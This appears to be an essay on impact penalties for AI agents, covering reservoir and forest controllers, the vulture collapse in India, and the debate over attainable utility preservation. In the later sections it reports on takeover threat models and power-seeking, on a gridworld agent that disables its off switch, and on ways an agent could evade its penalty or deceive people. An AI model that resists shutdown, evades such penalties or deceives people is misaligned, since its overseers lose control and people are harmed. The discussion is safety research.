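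One-way effects are especially easy to leave out of a model. The river below a dam does not affect how much water is behind the dam, so a variable for the river would not improve the agent's predictions of the lake. The dam environment built by Salaorni and colleagues, for example, uses daily records from Lake Como in northern Italy from 1946 to 2010. Each day the agent observes the water level, an average of past demand and the time of year, then chooses how much water to release. It loses reward for unmet demand, for letting the lake rise too high or fall too low, and for attempting releases outside the permitted range. It also loses reward for releasing more than the demand, which counts as waste even if the river needs the water.

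Salaorni and colleagues did not give this agent an impact penalty. A penalty computed from its observations would compare lake levels, so lowering the lake by ten centimetres would incur the same penalty whether the water went into a dry river bed or into a town that was already flooding. In tests on 13 years of data, the trained agent scored better than all four fixed strategies they compared it with, but the score does not account for the river either.

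The simulator does protect the river in one respect, by enforcing a minimum release (5 cubic metres per second by default) whatever the agent chooses. This limit on the agent's actions does not depend on any forecast of what happens downstream. It lapses in a severe drought, because the simulator releases nothing once the lake has fallen to its lowest permitted level.

Designers can include a river's ecology in the objective if they think of it. *MARLIN* (2025), a system for managing networks of reservoirs, includes a minimum ecological flow alongside flood safety, water supply and efficiency. But each reservoir's controller receives only local information, and a single figure for flow leaves out water temperature and oxygen content, which fish also depend on.

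Models of markets have similar boundaries. Salaorni and colleagues include an agent that trades euros for dollars, and assume that its actions don't affect market prices. This is sensible for one small trader, but it makes the price forecast the same for every action, so a penalty on price changes would always be zero.

The same assumption can fail when many copies of an agent act at once. Another of their agents decides whether a household with a 3-kilowatt solar installation should store its surplus electricity or sell it, and takes the price as given. One house cannot affect a national grid, but if a million houses used the same trained agent and all sold their surplus in the same sunny hour, they would put up to 3 gigawatts onto the grid, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Each agent would have forecast no effect on the grid, which would have been almost exactly right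 for its own house's sale.

Harm can also accumulate when an action's effects leave the range of the agent's model and never return. An agent that repeatedly releases polluted water, for example, never gets a correction, so it has no reason to stop.

### Discounting and short look-ahead

A model can include the right feature in the right place and still miss a harm that comes too late. Sometimes the cut-off is abrupt, as with the agent at Lake Como, which trains on one-year episodes, so its training leaves out damage that begins in the second year.

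Discounting has a more gradual effect. It weights a result $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. The table shows the weight a harm keeps if each step is one day.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Harm in 1 year | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.6% | about $10^{-16}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-80}$ |
| 0.999 | 69% | 2.6% | about $10^{-8}$ |
| 0.9999 | 96% | 69% | 16% |

The length of the time step matters as much as the discount factor. If each step is a year, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves future rewards with 90% of their weight after ten years and 61% after fifty. A designer who reuses the same factor in a project with daily decisions cuts the agent's horizon to 1/365 of its length.

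Discounting future rewards is useful because it keeps the total reward finite in tasks with no fixed end. It also makes learning easier, since results in the distant future depend on many events besides the agent's action. A lift controller works just as well if rewards a year away are ignored. A designer could give the penalty a higher discount factor than the task reward, but the agent would then need accurate forecasts thousands of steps ahead.

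*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulated fishery in which a short-sighted agent depletes the fish stock. The survey includes this agent to reproduce the textbook collapse. The stock can replace at most 1 unit per step, but the agent takes the permitted maximum of 1.5 units every time, and the stock is gone in about fifteen steps. The simulation lets the agent take the full 1.5 units as long as that many remain, so the catch stays constant almost to the end, and anyone who tracked only the catch would see no warning.

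Fish catches are easier to count than fish stocks. *Optimal Harvesting under Stochastic Control* (2026), which derives rules for how much to fish under uncertainty, uses a country's annual catch as a stand-in for its fish stock. The paper acknowledges that this may not capture the ecological processes that determine how many fish there are, and that national totals hide differences between species, regions and ecosystems.

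A longer horizon does not always protect the environment. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, study an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, an agent can put low pressure on it for a certain reward $r_l$, or high pressure for a larger reward $r_h$ with a chance $\delta$ of collapse at each step. The degraded environment yields nothing, and under low pressure it has a chance $\rho$ of recovering at each step. It follows from their definitions that high pressure is worth

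$$v = \frac{r_h\,(1-\delta)}{1 + \dfrac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\rho}}$$

per step on average, with later steps discounted, while low pressure is worth $r_l$.

When $r_h = 1$, $r_l = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 does best by applying high pressure as long as the chance of collapse is below about 35% per step. Without discounting, the limit is still about 14%. At a 10% chance of collapse, an agent that cares equally about all future steps therefore chooses high pressure, and the environment is degraded a third of the time.

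This agent's model is complete and correct, so the damage comes entirely from what the agent values. An impact penalty on collapse could change its choice, but not if the penalty's look-ahead ends before the collapse.

### AI systems that manage fish and forests

Researchers have begun training agents to make decisions about living resources. None of the systems described here uses an impact penalty, so they are evidence about which features designers include and which ones agents learn to protect.

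Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, trained rules for how heavily to fish walleye, a freshwater fish, in lakes in Alberta, Canada. Their simulated population has 20 age classes, but the rules use only the total weight of the fish and, in some cases, their average weight, both from a yearly survey. A lake with 1,000 fish of 100 grams has the same total weight as a lake with 50 fish of 2 kilograms, although the second may have far more adults able to spawn.

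Knowing the average weight of the fish improved the results when the goal was to catch trophy-sized fish. To the researchers' surprise, it did not help when the goal was a large or steady total catch. A manager who wants the largest catch therefore has good reason to leave average weight out, but a rule without it cannot distinguish a lake full of old fish from one that has lost them. The usual test for including a feature is whether it helps with the task, and a feature that fails this test may still be needed to detect a side effect.

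Forests change even more slowly. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 years of managing a northern forest on permafrost. Each year the agent plants or thins trees and chooses the share of conifers. It receives one reward mainly for the carbon the forest stores and another for keeping heat out of the permafrost. The permafrost reward counts warming 2.5 times as heavily as cooling because thaw is often irreversible.

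Agents rewarded only for carbon learned quickly and raised tree density to 1,280 per hectare. Agents rewarded only for protecting the permafrost hardly improved. Dsouza and colleagues explain that planting increases carbon clearly and immediately, while its effect on the permafrost is delayed and noisy. Learning to protect the permafrost may also be harder because the agents observe carbon stocks and recent carbon trends but not the temperature of the deep soil.

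When agents had to balance storing carbon with protecting permafrost, one settled on dense conifers, which stored carbon but failed to protect the permafrost. Another learned a more balanced strategy after its training skipped sites where it was making little progress. So including a slow process in the simulator and the reward is not always enough, although a better training method can help. Neither reward includes biodiversity, and Dsouza and colleagues leave measures of species richness and habitat quality to future work.

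A more encouraging result comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), in which a trained agent kept a simulated ecosystem from crossing a tipping point far more successfully than a simple rule that offset each further decline. The agent had the model and objective it needed, because the simulator contained the tipping point and the reward gave the healthy state a higher value than the degraded one.

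### A cattle drug and the vultures of South Asia

A well-studied case from India, which did not involve AI, illustrates how large a slow and indirect harm can become (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024, *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*). The common painkiller diclofenac came onto the market in 1973. After a patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies began to sell cheap versions, and in 1994 farmers started giving the drug to their cattle. It did not harm the cattle or people, but vultures that fed on the carcass of a treated animal developed kidney failure and died within weeks.

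India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, and over 95% of them disappeared within a few years in the late 1990s. A group of vultures can strip a dead cow in 40 minutes, and no other scavenger is as good at this. Without them, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers. Dogs and rats, which spread rabies and other diseases, had more to eat.

Researchers identified the cause only in 2004. The government banned the drug for animals in 2006, but illegal use continued and the vultures have not recovered. The Wildlife Institute of India's *IDWH Vulture Report 2025* (2025) still describes four resident species as critically endangered.

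Anyone modelling the cattle drug in 1994 would have included its price, its effect on cattle and perhaps its safety for people. They would have had no obvious reason to include vultures, and little data on them. Frank and Sudarshan knew of no regional vulture counts from before the collapse, and the Wildlife Institute of India calls its 2023 to 2025 assessment the first systematic one nationwide. A model trained on the records of the time could not have learned the link between the drug and vulture deaths.

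Frank and Sudarshan estimated the number of deaths by comparing districts whose habitat had suited vultures with districts where it had not. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until 1993 and then diverged. In their preferred estimate, the collapse added 0.48 deaths per 1,000 people a year in the vulture districts between 2000 and 2005, an increase of 4.7% over the earlier national rate. They estimated the total at 104,386 extra deaths a year in a population of 430 million, and the cost at $69.4 billion a year. The increase was larger in towns, which often have carcass dumps on their outskirts, and in districts with a lot of livestock, as expected if uneaten carcasses contributed to the deaths.

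The case shows how large such a harm can be. It is not evidence of how often AI systems would cause similar harm, because no AI agent chose the drug and no impact penalty failed.

The figure is also in dispute. When Frank and Sudarshan applied their preferred method to 324 districts instead of 153, the estimate fell to 0.26 deaths per 1,000 and became imprecise, although the effect in towns remained clear. Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues (2024), in *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?*, reanalysed the data and concluded that nobody can reliably estimate the number of deaths. They argue that the maps of where vultures lived are too rough, and that districts may have become better at registering deaths. They found that recorded death rates became more similar across districts over time, as would be expected if registration improved most where it had been worst.

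Dalvi and colleagues also object that rabies and waterborne disease declined nationally in those years. This objection is weaker, because the estimate is based on the difference between districts, which can widen while the national rate falls. They accept that diclofenac is linked to the vultures' decline and that public health may have suffered. A tenth of the estimate would still exceed 10,000 deaths a year, but their critique does not rule out an even smaller number.

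## The view that indirect signs of harm are enough

A large harm usually affects more than its victim. When India's vultures declined, carcasses they would have eaten rotted in the open, and people could see this without counting the birds. Some researchers have hoped that an impact penalty could work the same way. On this view, the agent's model doesn't need to represent the victim, as long as every large harm also changes something the model does represent.

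### Twenty billion questions

The proposal known as twenty billion questions applies this idea to an AI that might become powerful enough to take over the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) subtract a weighted penalty $R$ from the AI's utility for completing its task. They cap that utility but not $R$, so success at the task cannot outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

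Their baseline is a world in which the AI never started. They imagine that the start signal has to cross an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare the futures it expects if the signal gets through ($X$) with those it expects if the signal is blocked ($\neg X$).

Armstrong and Levinstein coarse-grain the world with a long and varied list of variables. Besides air pressure and share prices, they suggest the average brightness of the night at the South Pole and the speed at which Io, a moon of Jupiter, rotates. For each possible world $w$, the world vector $V_w$ gives the value of every variable on the list. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they have the same vector:

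$$v \cong w \iff V_v = V_w.$$

The penalty is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any cell:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI works with its own best estimate of $R$. The definitions can also be rough. For example, a designer could define the closing prices in Shanghai as the signal on a particular wire. If there were no stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, and the AI would still have to account for the change. The list only has to leave out variables that are too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use.

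Each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of cells, so a few hundred questions give more cells than there are particles in the reachable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that it will rapidly become harder for the AI to find a large-impact plan that satisfies every constraint. They accept that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it liked, but they aim to catch the AI before it begins to make sweeping changes.

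This argument is plausible for takeover. An AI that builds factories across a continent will change electricity use, prices, traffic and the amount of light at night, even if its model has no variable for the people who live there.

### Faint signs and missing links

Taken literally, the formula for $R$ can miss a large impact because each of the many cells has a tiny probability. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells if the AI stays off, and into any of a million different cells if it is on. The two sets of possible futures don't overlap, yet $R$ is only one in a million. Adding up the differences over all cells would fix this, as would comparing the answers to each question separately. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one example and mention that softer versions could work.

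Many serious harms would barely show even if the answers were compared one by one. In the earlier chemical plant example, a by-product in the drinking water gave 50 people a year a serious illness. Suppose the plant's model has no variable for the by-product or the water, but does include the question of whether local hospitals will admit more than 60,000 patients this year. If admissions normally average 60,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, then 50 more patients raise the probability of a "yes" from 50% to about 52%. A penalty strict enough to prevent that shift would also prevent much ordinary work that shifts some other answer by two percentage points. Armstrong and Levinstein want effects that can't be distinguished from normal variation to count as low impact, so the measure would be working as they intended.

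The model registers even these two points only if it connects the plant to the hospitals. Otherwise $R$ is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein see an advantage in an AI's limited foresight. When the AI finds a variable hard to predict, its two probabilities for that variable are closer together, which helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But the same limits hide any accidental harm that a better model would have predicted.

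They also propose a measure that doesn't require a list of variables. The measure is how much data about the world, perhaps 50 years later, an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on. An AI that had transformed the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. But the AI still has to estimate what the ideal reasoner would find, using its own limited ability to predict.

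### Turner's case for goals defined on observations

Alex Turner, the lead author of the paper on attainable utility preservation, had made a more ambitious case in 2018. Turner argued that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals, not a change in any list of variables. The first version of AUP accordingly did without states. It used only the agent's history $h$, the sequence of its own actions and observations. A goal $u$ gives each stretch of history a score between 0 and 1, and $Q_u(h,a)$ is the best score the agent can expect over the following steps if it now takes action $a$. In simplified form, the penalty is

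$$\text{Penalty}(h,a) = \sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)} \left| Q_u(h,a) - Q_u(h,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The sum covers every goal that a computer could evaluate, and $\ell(u)$ is the length in bits of a program for $u$, so simpler goals get more weight. The goals and histories can be defined without referring to rivers or vases. Turner therefore claimed that the method worked under any ontology, meaning any account of what the world is made of.

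Turner argued that a penalty based on such arbitrary goals can protect things people care about because power, such as energy, money and freedom from shutdown, helps with almost any goal. An action that gains or uses up a lot of it therefore changes how attainable nearly all goals are, however absurd. Turner thought it plausible that a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on, would be enough for an advanced agent. For a robot on a factory floor, goals loosely related to cleaning and stacking pallets might make it move around fairly carefully.

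Turner also expected people's reactions to serve as a sign of harm. If people dislike what an agent does, they may switch it off, which would affect all its goals at once. Suppose an action raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 3%. Every goal that needs the agent to be running loses about 2% of its attainable value, whatever people objected to. Turner accepted that the agent might still do small, bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

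This approach is attractive because it doesn't require a correct description of human values. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Turner said he thought very few objectives would lead a powerful optimiser to a non-catastrophic outcome, and that finding one is probably hard. AUP is meant to let an agent do well according to the true human goal without knowing what that goal is.

### What the theorem guarantees

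Turner supported the 2018 proposal with a theorem called "no free attainable utility". Let $u_A$ be the agent's own goal. If an action changes how well the agent could achieve it,

$$Q_{u_A}(h,a) \neq Q_{u_A}(h,\varnothing),$$

then there is at least one other goal $u$ for which $Q_u(h,a) \neq Q_u(h,\varnothing)$. Turner's proof considers an action that makes some observation more likely, where $u_A$ gives that observation a high score. Any other goal that values the same observation becomes more attainable too. Turner concluded that no plan can advance the agent's goal and leave its ability to achieve every other goal unchanged.

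The theorem is true but weak, because it guarantees that some other goal is affected without guaranteeing that the harmed feature counts. That goal could be $u_A/2$, which gives every history half the score that $u_A$ does. It counts as a different goal, and its attainable utility changes whenever that of $u_A$ changes. The other goal could also score the action itself, for example by giving 1 if the agent opens the valve and 0 if it does nothing. Neither goal measures what happens to the river. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, read the result as showing that the penalty biases the agent towards inaction.

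Shah also pointed out that the guarantee can fail if the penalty covers fewer goals. Suppose broken vases and flowerpots can never be repaired, and each auxiliary goal values some mixture of intact vases and intact flowerpots. There are infinitely many such goals, but if all the vases and flowerpots are already broken, no action can make any of these goals more or less attainable, so the agent receives no penalty for anything it does.

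### What the agent could later observe

Replacing states with observations does change which harms the penalty can miss. Let $\pi$ be a later course of action, which may depend on what the agent observes along the way. Suppose that for two actions $a$ and $b$, the model predicts the same future observations under every $\pi$:

$$p(o_{\text{future}} \mid h, a, \pi) = p(o_{\text{future}} \mid h, b, \pi) \quad \text{for all } \pi.$$

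For any goal defined on those observations, $Q_u$ is the highest expected score over all $\pi$. Every $\pi$ has the same expected score after $a$ as after $b$, so the highest scores are equal: $Q_u(h,a) = Q_u(h,b)$. The only exceptions are goals that score the choice between $a$ and $b$ directly. Turner's penalty mostly excludes these because it scores what happens after the agent's plan has ended.

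Penalizing changes in how attainable different goals are is better than penalizing changes to a fixed list of features. A robot with a camera could drive to the river and look. Fouling the river would change what the robot would see there, so some goals would become more or less attainable. A controller that receives only reactor temperatures has no way to look at the river.

The robot's model still has to predict what the camera would show. Krakovna raised this objection in 2018, doubting that the method could avoid choosing a representation. Krakovna argued that the observations would be raw pixels, but the agent's model would have to work with higher-level features, and the choice of those features would affect the penalty. Turner replied that the goals are defined only on actions and observations. That is true, but Krakovna was right that the model's predictions depend on its features.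 If the model does not link the factory to the river, the images it predicts will not show the harm either.

A correct forecast may not make much difference either. If the shortest program that recognises polluted water in camera images is 1,000 bits long, a goal based on it has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. Turner acknowledged that most of the weight in this version does not fall on the complex goals people care about, but suspected that the penalty would still capture shifts in power.

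Simpler goals might depend on the colour of the water, but the agent can often achieve them somewhere else. Turner gave the example of an agent that permanently paints part of a wall yellow. If its goal is to see few yellow pixels, it can look at another part of the room, so its attainable utility hardly changes. Turner considered this a strength, since painting a wall is not serious. But an agent with a goal of seeing clean water could likewise point its camera at a different river.

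The power argument has a similar gap. Turner used the agent's ability to achieve its goals as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs. But a chemical plant's controller does not need drinking water, so poisoning the supply of half a million people does not reduce its ability to achieve its goals. The setting that releases the poison also saves energy, so the main change in the controller's abilities may be a small gain.

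### The condition Turner added in 2019

The following year, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019, as TurnTrout), Turner presented the idea as an account of how people judge impact. Turner asked readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus after forgetting what everything is made of. The bonus would feel just as important as before, which suggests that people's sense of impact does not depend on a detailed description of the world.

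The post adds that the ontology cannot be ridiculous, for example by treating everything as a single state, but that any ontology will do if it lets you represent what you care about. This requirement is sensible, but with it the post's claim no longer covers harm to things people care about that the model leaves out. People care about their drinking water, so a model that omits it does not meet the requirement.

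In the comments on the post, a reader objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to measure impact in this sense. Turner replied that the theory explained why people find things impactful and did not yet specify what to build. Matthew Barnett, another reader, cited the AUP paper's finding that agents with the penalty tended to remain able to pursue the correct reward function even when it was not among their auxiliary goals.

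This finding is the best experimental support for the view, since it suggests that AUP can protect a goal nobody listed. But the agents in those tests had complete lists of states, so the finding is no evidence that AUP can protect a feature missing from the agent's model.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, raised a further difficulty in a comment on Turner's post. People's goals refer to variables in their own models, and some of those variables may not correspond to anything real. Someone who believes in ghosts may care whether the ghosts are happy. If an AI preserves that person's expectation of happy ghosts, it has a reason to deceive the person. Turner agreed, and added that an AI preserving people's estimates of their own prospects might distract a driver who was about to notice a cliff, because noticing it would lower the driver's estimate.

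In 2018, Turner assessed AUP against a list of criteria. One required a measure of impact to be independent of how the agent represents the world, and Turner marked AUP as meeting it. Turner no longer endorses this way of grading impact measures, according to a note now on the original list.

### Can an agent with a bad model do much damage?

Turner did consider inaccurate models in 2018 and left the question open, but leaned towards thinking that they would rarely allow a high impact, because an agent with a terrible model is unlikely to be capable of one. This argument depends on the assumption that nobody would start the agent near the means of causing great harm.

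The view holds for an agent whose model is bad at everything, because such an agent would probably run a chemical plant so poorly that its owners would switch it off. But a model can be good in one area and bad in another, as was the model used by the controller whose plant polluted the drinking water.

Companies are also likely to choose agents for their skill at the task, so an agent may run a plant without ever being tested on what it knows about the people downstream. Turner's assumption about the starting position then fails as well, because the agent's job is to control equipment that can do great harm.

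Turner expected AUP to be less reliable for less intelligent agents, which might not understand how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. He expected the method to become fully robust at some point before human-level intelligence. Until then, an agent could be competent enough to cause damage but still miss the connections the penalty depends on.

The argument from bad models is stronger when the danger is takeover. To seize control from people, an agent has to predict how they will respond and work out which resources it needs. This would be very difficult without modeling people or institutions, and an agent that models them already represents many of the features a penalty could use.

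### Penalising power instead of side effects

People who hold this view can therefore reply that it was always mainly about catastrophes, not polluted rivers. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote about AIs that might turn the planet's resources into paperclips. Turner's later work relied on the "catastrophic convergence conjecture", which states that when an AI's goals conflict with people's, the best way for the AI to achieve its goals tends to be catastrophic because it involves seeking power. If the conjecture is true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. In 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

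Even with takeover as the target, Turner found a way around auxiliary goals. A very capable agent could build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing an auxiliary goal and holds it back to its original level. The attainability of that goal would then stay the same while the agent gained power for its own purposes. In response, Turner proposed in 2020 that the penalty should track the agent's own reward. Let $V(s)$ be the most reward that the agent could collect from state $s$, let $s_a$ be the next state if it acts, and let $s_\varnothing$ be the next state if it does nothing. The penalty for an action is

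$$\lambda \, \frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_\varnothing)],\; 0\big)}{V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator measures how much more future reward the agent could earn than if it had done nothing. The denominator is the reward it would lose by idling for one step, which keeps the penalty from vanishing when the changes are small. The formula does not penalise decreases, because Turner did not want to penalise an agent for choosing a cautious plan.

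Krakovna objected that this version could not avoid side effects even in principle. When the robot crosses a room, a step that breaks the vase receives the same penalty as a step across empty floor if both leave the robot equally far from its goal, even if its model represents the vase perfectly. AUP with random auxiliary goals can at least penalise the loss of the vase.

Turner agreed that the new version would do badly in SafeLife, a set of test environments in which an agent can destroy living patterns on a grid. But he did not think SafeLife was a relevant test, because it contains no other agents over whom the agent could gain power. Krakovna was not reassured by an agent that refrained from seeking power if it destroyed all the green patterns and nobody could make new ones.

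They also disagreed about how far experiments had validated the method. Turner had tried it in one gridworld, where people might want to switch the agent off. An agent using an earlier version of AUP disabled its off switch when $\lambda$ was 1 or less, but with the new version it did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less. Krakovna thought this evidence was far from enough, and suggested a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, take over the world while doing so, or do nothing. To pass, the method would have to produce the first outcome, not switch between the other two as $\lambda$ changed.

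Shah doubted that the underlying idea was clear. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without upgrading any machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or find a better source of steel. Armstrong found a different problem, which was that the agent could build a second agent that pursues the goal and restricts what the first one can do. The first agent would then incur no more penalties, because it could do no better by acting than by doing nothing. Turner accepted that the equations did not work as well as hoped, but still thought there might be a better way to express the idea.

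The most important disagreement is whether large harms require power-seeking. Krakovna noted that a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war could be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. An AI that earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory might accidentally let one escape. If the resulting pandemic did not help the AI design more viruses, Turner's penalty would penalize it for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

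Turner suspected that smaller side effects might matter less once an AI was intelligent enough, because it would realise that breaking vases gets it into trouble and would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. This may be true of vases, but it is less convincing for harms that people are slow to trace, such as the poisoning of India's vultures.

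## The view that better learned models will close the gap

People wrote most of the models described so far by hand, each for a single purpose such as releasing water from a lake or running a lift. A model that an agent learned from far more data and used for many kinds of task should leave less out, and an impact penalty computed from it should miss less. Turner made a similar prediction in 2018, that AUP would become more robust as agents became more intelligent. The view has gained support since then. Researchers have proved that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their environment, and language models have acquired broader knowledge than any hand-built model had.

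### What a general agent has to learn

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals has learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that stay the same over time. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

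A goal in their setting is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the storeroom and then the loading bay, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, it must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that an ideal agent would achieve 80% of the time.

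Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Their method gives the agent goals that can be met in either of two ways and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a valve sometimes jams when the agent opens it. The goal might be to see either at most three jams in ten openings or more than three, and the agent must commit to one at the start. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative. If it picks "at most three", the chance of a jam is probably below about 35%. Goals with other thresholds narrow the estimate.

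The bound tightens as the agent's goals get deeper. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences. The theorem applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's main assumption: in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals on average. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partially observed environments and less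 general agents.

The best theoretical support for the view is the claim that no agent can become general without a world model. If that is right, designers who want general agents will get world models whether they plan to or not, and the models will improve along with the agents. Many agents have no explicit model from which to compute an impact penalty, but the method of Richens and colleagues could in principle extract a model from them.

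### Features that matter to none of the goals

The guarantee covers every state only because the agent has to be good at goals that refer to every state. Suppose a state has two parts, a factory's machinery and a river. All the agent's goals concern the machinery, and the river never affects the machinery. The agent can then achieve every goal as well as possible while ignoring the river. The same policy would be ideal whether or not the factory's process pollutes the river, so the policy contains no information about whether it does.

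Richens and colleagues use an argument of this kind for agents whose goals all concern the next step. They construct such an agent that is optimal for any transition probabilities, which proves that it does not need a world model.

The theorem applies to the river only if the river matters to some goal, directly or through its effects. If dirty water later corroded the factory's pumps, an agent that was good at long sequences of goals involving the pumps would have to learn the connection. The result is therefore more reassuring for general-purpose assistants than for specialised controllers. An assistant that serves a whole town will eventually have to plan a fishing trip on the river, which the controller of a chemical plant will never have to do. Designers also do not usually aim for complete models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) advises that a model only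 has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

The bound also leaves a gap for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001 per operation, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 51 may misjudge that probability by about 0.0067, more than six times its actual value. An agent that treated the accident as impossible would therefore be within the bound. At a plant that performed the operation 100 times a day, the accident would happen about every ten days.

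The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also rules out irreversible harm. In such an environment, a shattered vase can always be made whole and an extinct species can always return. The proof relies on it because the agent must be able to go back and try the same action many times. Mathematicians who study planning often make this assumption, but irreversible harms are the ones that most need a penalty.

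Extracting a model from an agent would be laborious, too. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With five actions, the factory described earlier, which has 1,024 states, would have more than five million. Whoever runs the method must also write goals about each state, so they cannot ask about the river unless they have thought of it. Richens and colleagues leave developing scalable methods to future work.

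### A penalty computed from a learned representation

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports the most direct experiment on the question. The researchers used SafeLife, the test environments whose relevance Turner and Krakovna disputed. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for making grey cells in marked areas or removing red cells. Fragile patterns of green cells earn it nothing, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

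Giving every state a random value, as in the 2019 gridworlds, is practical for dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions. So the researchers first had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and recorded its observations as images. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, to reduce each recorded image to a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal.

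A second network then trained for a million steps to predict how well the agent could achieve this goal after each possible action. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent, which was never told that green cells mattered, trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while the weight $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The main baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. Another baseline used a "naive" penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state.

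| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Naive penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower than PPO's | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

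Turner and colleagues also tried DQN (another standard algorithm without a penalty) and a version of AUP that replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the image. DQN eventually earned more reward than AUP on the first task but did very badly on the last. AUP with the random weighting had 48% lower side effects than PPO on the last task but achieved little on the others.

These results are impressive for a penalty based on one number that nobody chose by hand, but they are uneven. When the researchers varied the settings on the first task, AUP always caused fewer side effects than PPO, but its default version caused just over half as many as PPO, rather than 28% as many. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and compressing the images to more than one number usually led to more side effects, perhaps because the resulting goals were harder to learn.

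A single number can provide some protection even though it merges an enormous number of different grids, because it only defines the auxiliary goal. The network that estimates how achievable the goal is receives the grid itself, including the green cells, so its estimates can differ between an action that destroys a green pattern and one that doesn't. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, which would explain why almost any goal provides some protection. They also consider whether the penalty happened to guide the agent towards its task, since on two tasks the agent earned more reward with the penalty than PPO earned without it.

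The experiment does not test whether the penalty prevents harm to features missing from the agent's inputs. The agent observed a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on itself and could directly affect only the cells around it, so it saw every green pattern it touched. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that more distant effects might not show up in the auxiliary values, and that they had not tested the method in partially observable environments. They also evaluated the agents in the same environments used for training. A harder test would hide the green cells from the networks that compute the penalty but still count the damage to those cells. If the agent still spared them, that would be strong evidence that a learned penalty can protect features it does not represent.

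The 2025 agent that estimates an AUP-type penalty from imagined situations continues this approach, but the largest change since 2020 has been in how much information learned models contain before they start a task.

### What large language models add

A hand-built model lacks a feature unless somebody thinks to add it. A large language model learns from a vast amount of text about people, places and living things, most of it unrelated to any task it will later perform. A language model trained on text written since 2004, for example, could mention the vultures of South Asia when a farmer asks about painkillers for cattle.

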